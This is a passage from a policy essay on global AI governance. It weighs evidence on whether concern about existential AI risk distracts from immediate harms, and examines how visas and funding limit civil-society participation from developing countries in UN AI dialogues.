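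One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the same comparison showed a statistically insignificant rise of 0.11 points.

People also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction. That is a fair reading of mixed results, and more cautious than their title. Hoes was also careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A commentator on the safety side was less careful, writing in *Worries about AI are usually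 complements not substitutes* that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

The experiments tested members of the public in two rich countries, not diplomats. A survey respondent can rate every risk as serious, but a diplomat who spends time on rogue agents has less left for surveillance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiment is evidence against distraction among individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

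*Attention on existential risk from AI*, a forum post from late 2023, looked for signs that concern about existential risk was distracting institutions from other harms of AI. Its author worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the safety side. That autumn's American executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In August 2023, after interest in extinction had surged, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $200,000 in 2020. Online searches did not fall for most of the harms and campaigners the post checked.

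The author accepts that these tests are weak. Funders take months to change their priorities, and searches do not show what governments would otherwise have done. One finding supports the critics. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The author thought this reasonable because an international meeting should focus on global dangers. But a rights group from Kenya or Brazil might reply that the companies whose products cause local harm also operate globally.

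The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue included human rights and unequal access among their areas of convergence, but not loss of control. The Security Council is a better example for the critics, because company heads spoke there about catastrophe in September 2026 and no rights campaigner did. Whether distraction occurs at the UN seems to depend on who sets the agenda and invites the speakers, and surveys of the public can't measure that.

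### Who can afford to attend

Aneja and Gupta reported that over half of the submissions to the first Dialogue came from Asia and Africa, perhaps partly because a written submission requires staff time but no airfare. No regional count of attendees or speakers in Geneva appears to have been published, so it is unclear how many of those contributors were able to follow up their submissions in person.

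Organisations from developing countries say that many could not attend. On 6 May 2026, MAP-AI and the Swiss government held an online workshop about the AI summit that Switzerland will host in 2027, with more than 65 people from five regions. The organisers had planned to hold it in person in Zambia. Participants most consistently asked for money to attend such events, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Governments refuse visas, travel is expensive, and the groups that know most about AI's local effects can rarely afford a city like Geneva.

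Location can greatly affect attendance. The Indian summit in February was open to the public, and groups from developing countries took part in greater numbers than at any earlier summit. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) warned in April that fewer of these groups might attend once the meetings moved to Geneva, and pointed out that attendance does not guarantee influence. Even in Delhi, the organisers kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives.

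The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, may be harder still to attend. Many of those who want to go will need a visa from the United States, which voted against the Scientific Panel and has little reason to make the Dialogue a success. MAP-AI asked for help with travel and visas for New York in its March statement. The five coalitions repeated the request for visa support in July, after a late visa had kept at least one Indian speaker from Geneva.

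The coalitions have suggested several remedies. The Global Digital Rights Coalition wants organisers to consider visa rules when they choose a venue, and to let people take part online at reasonable local hours and over slow connections. It also wants protection against reprisals, because some activists risk punishment at home for criticising their governments at the UN. The Global Digital Justice Forum points to a trust fund that already supports the UN's Internet Governance Forum. Online access is the cheapest of these measures, but people who join online cannot talk to delegates in the corridors.

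Unequal funding widens the gap between organisations. The Future of Life Institute has more than 35 full-time staff and has received a gift worth several hundred million dollars. The largest grant to a rights-oriented AI group listed in the 2023 forum post was $1.33 million over three years, from the Ford Foundation. These figures cover only two donors and a few American groups, so they do not show what the whole field receives. They do suggest why one organisation can keep a team working on UN policy while another has to choose between paying for travel and paying salaries.

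Safety groups from developing countries face the same costs and may have fewer sources of help. The best-known safety organisations at the UN and their largest donors are based in North America and Europe. A new safety group in Nairobi would have to persuade a distant donor to fund its work or join one of the rights and development coalitions. Those coalitions have contacts at the UN and experience with visas, but the group would be working with people who regard "AI safety" as a preoccupation of rich countries.

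This makes that view harder to change. If nearly everyone who speaks about loss of control comes from Berkeley, London or Paris, a delegate from Ghana could reasonably conclude that the subject mainly concerns those places. Concordia AI, which is Chinese, was a useful exception in Geneva. AI Safety Connect held its Delhi session in February with an Indian organisation, the Digital Empowerment Foundation, according to Digital Watch. A local partner can bring people who would never fly to a safety conference in Europe, though it matters whether the partner also helps to choose the subject.

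Well-funded safety groups could pay for some of this. A travel grant for an African researcher who tests models in Hausa or Swahili would cost much less than a reception in New York, and the researcher could explain to diplomats both a safety failure and its local effects. The researcher would have to be free to disagree with the donor, or rights groups would reasonably see the grant as a way to buy a more diverse list of speakers.
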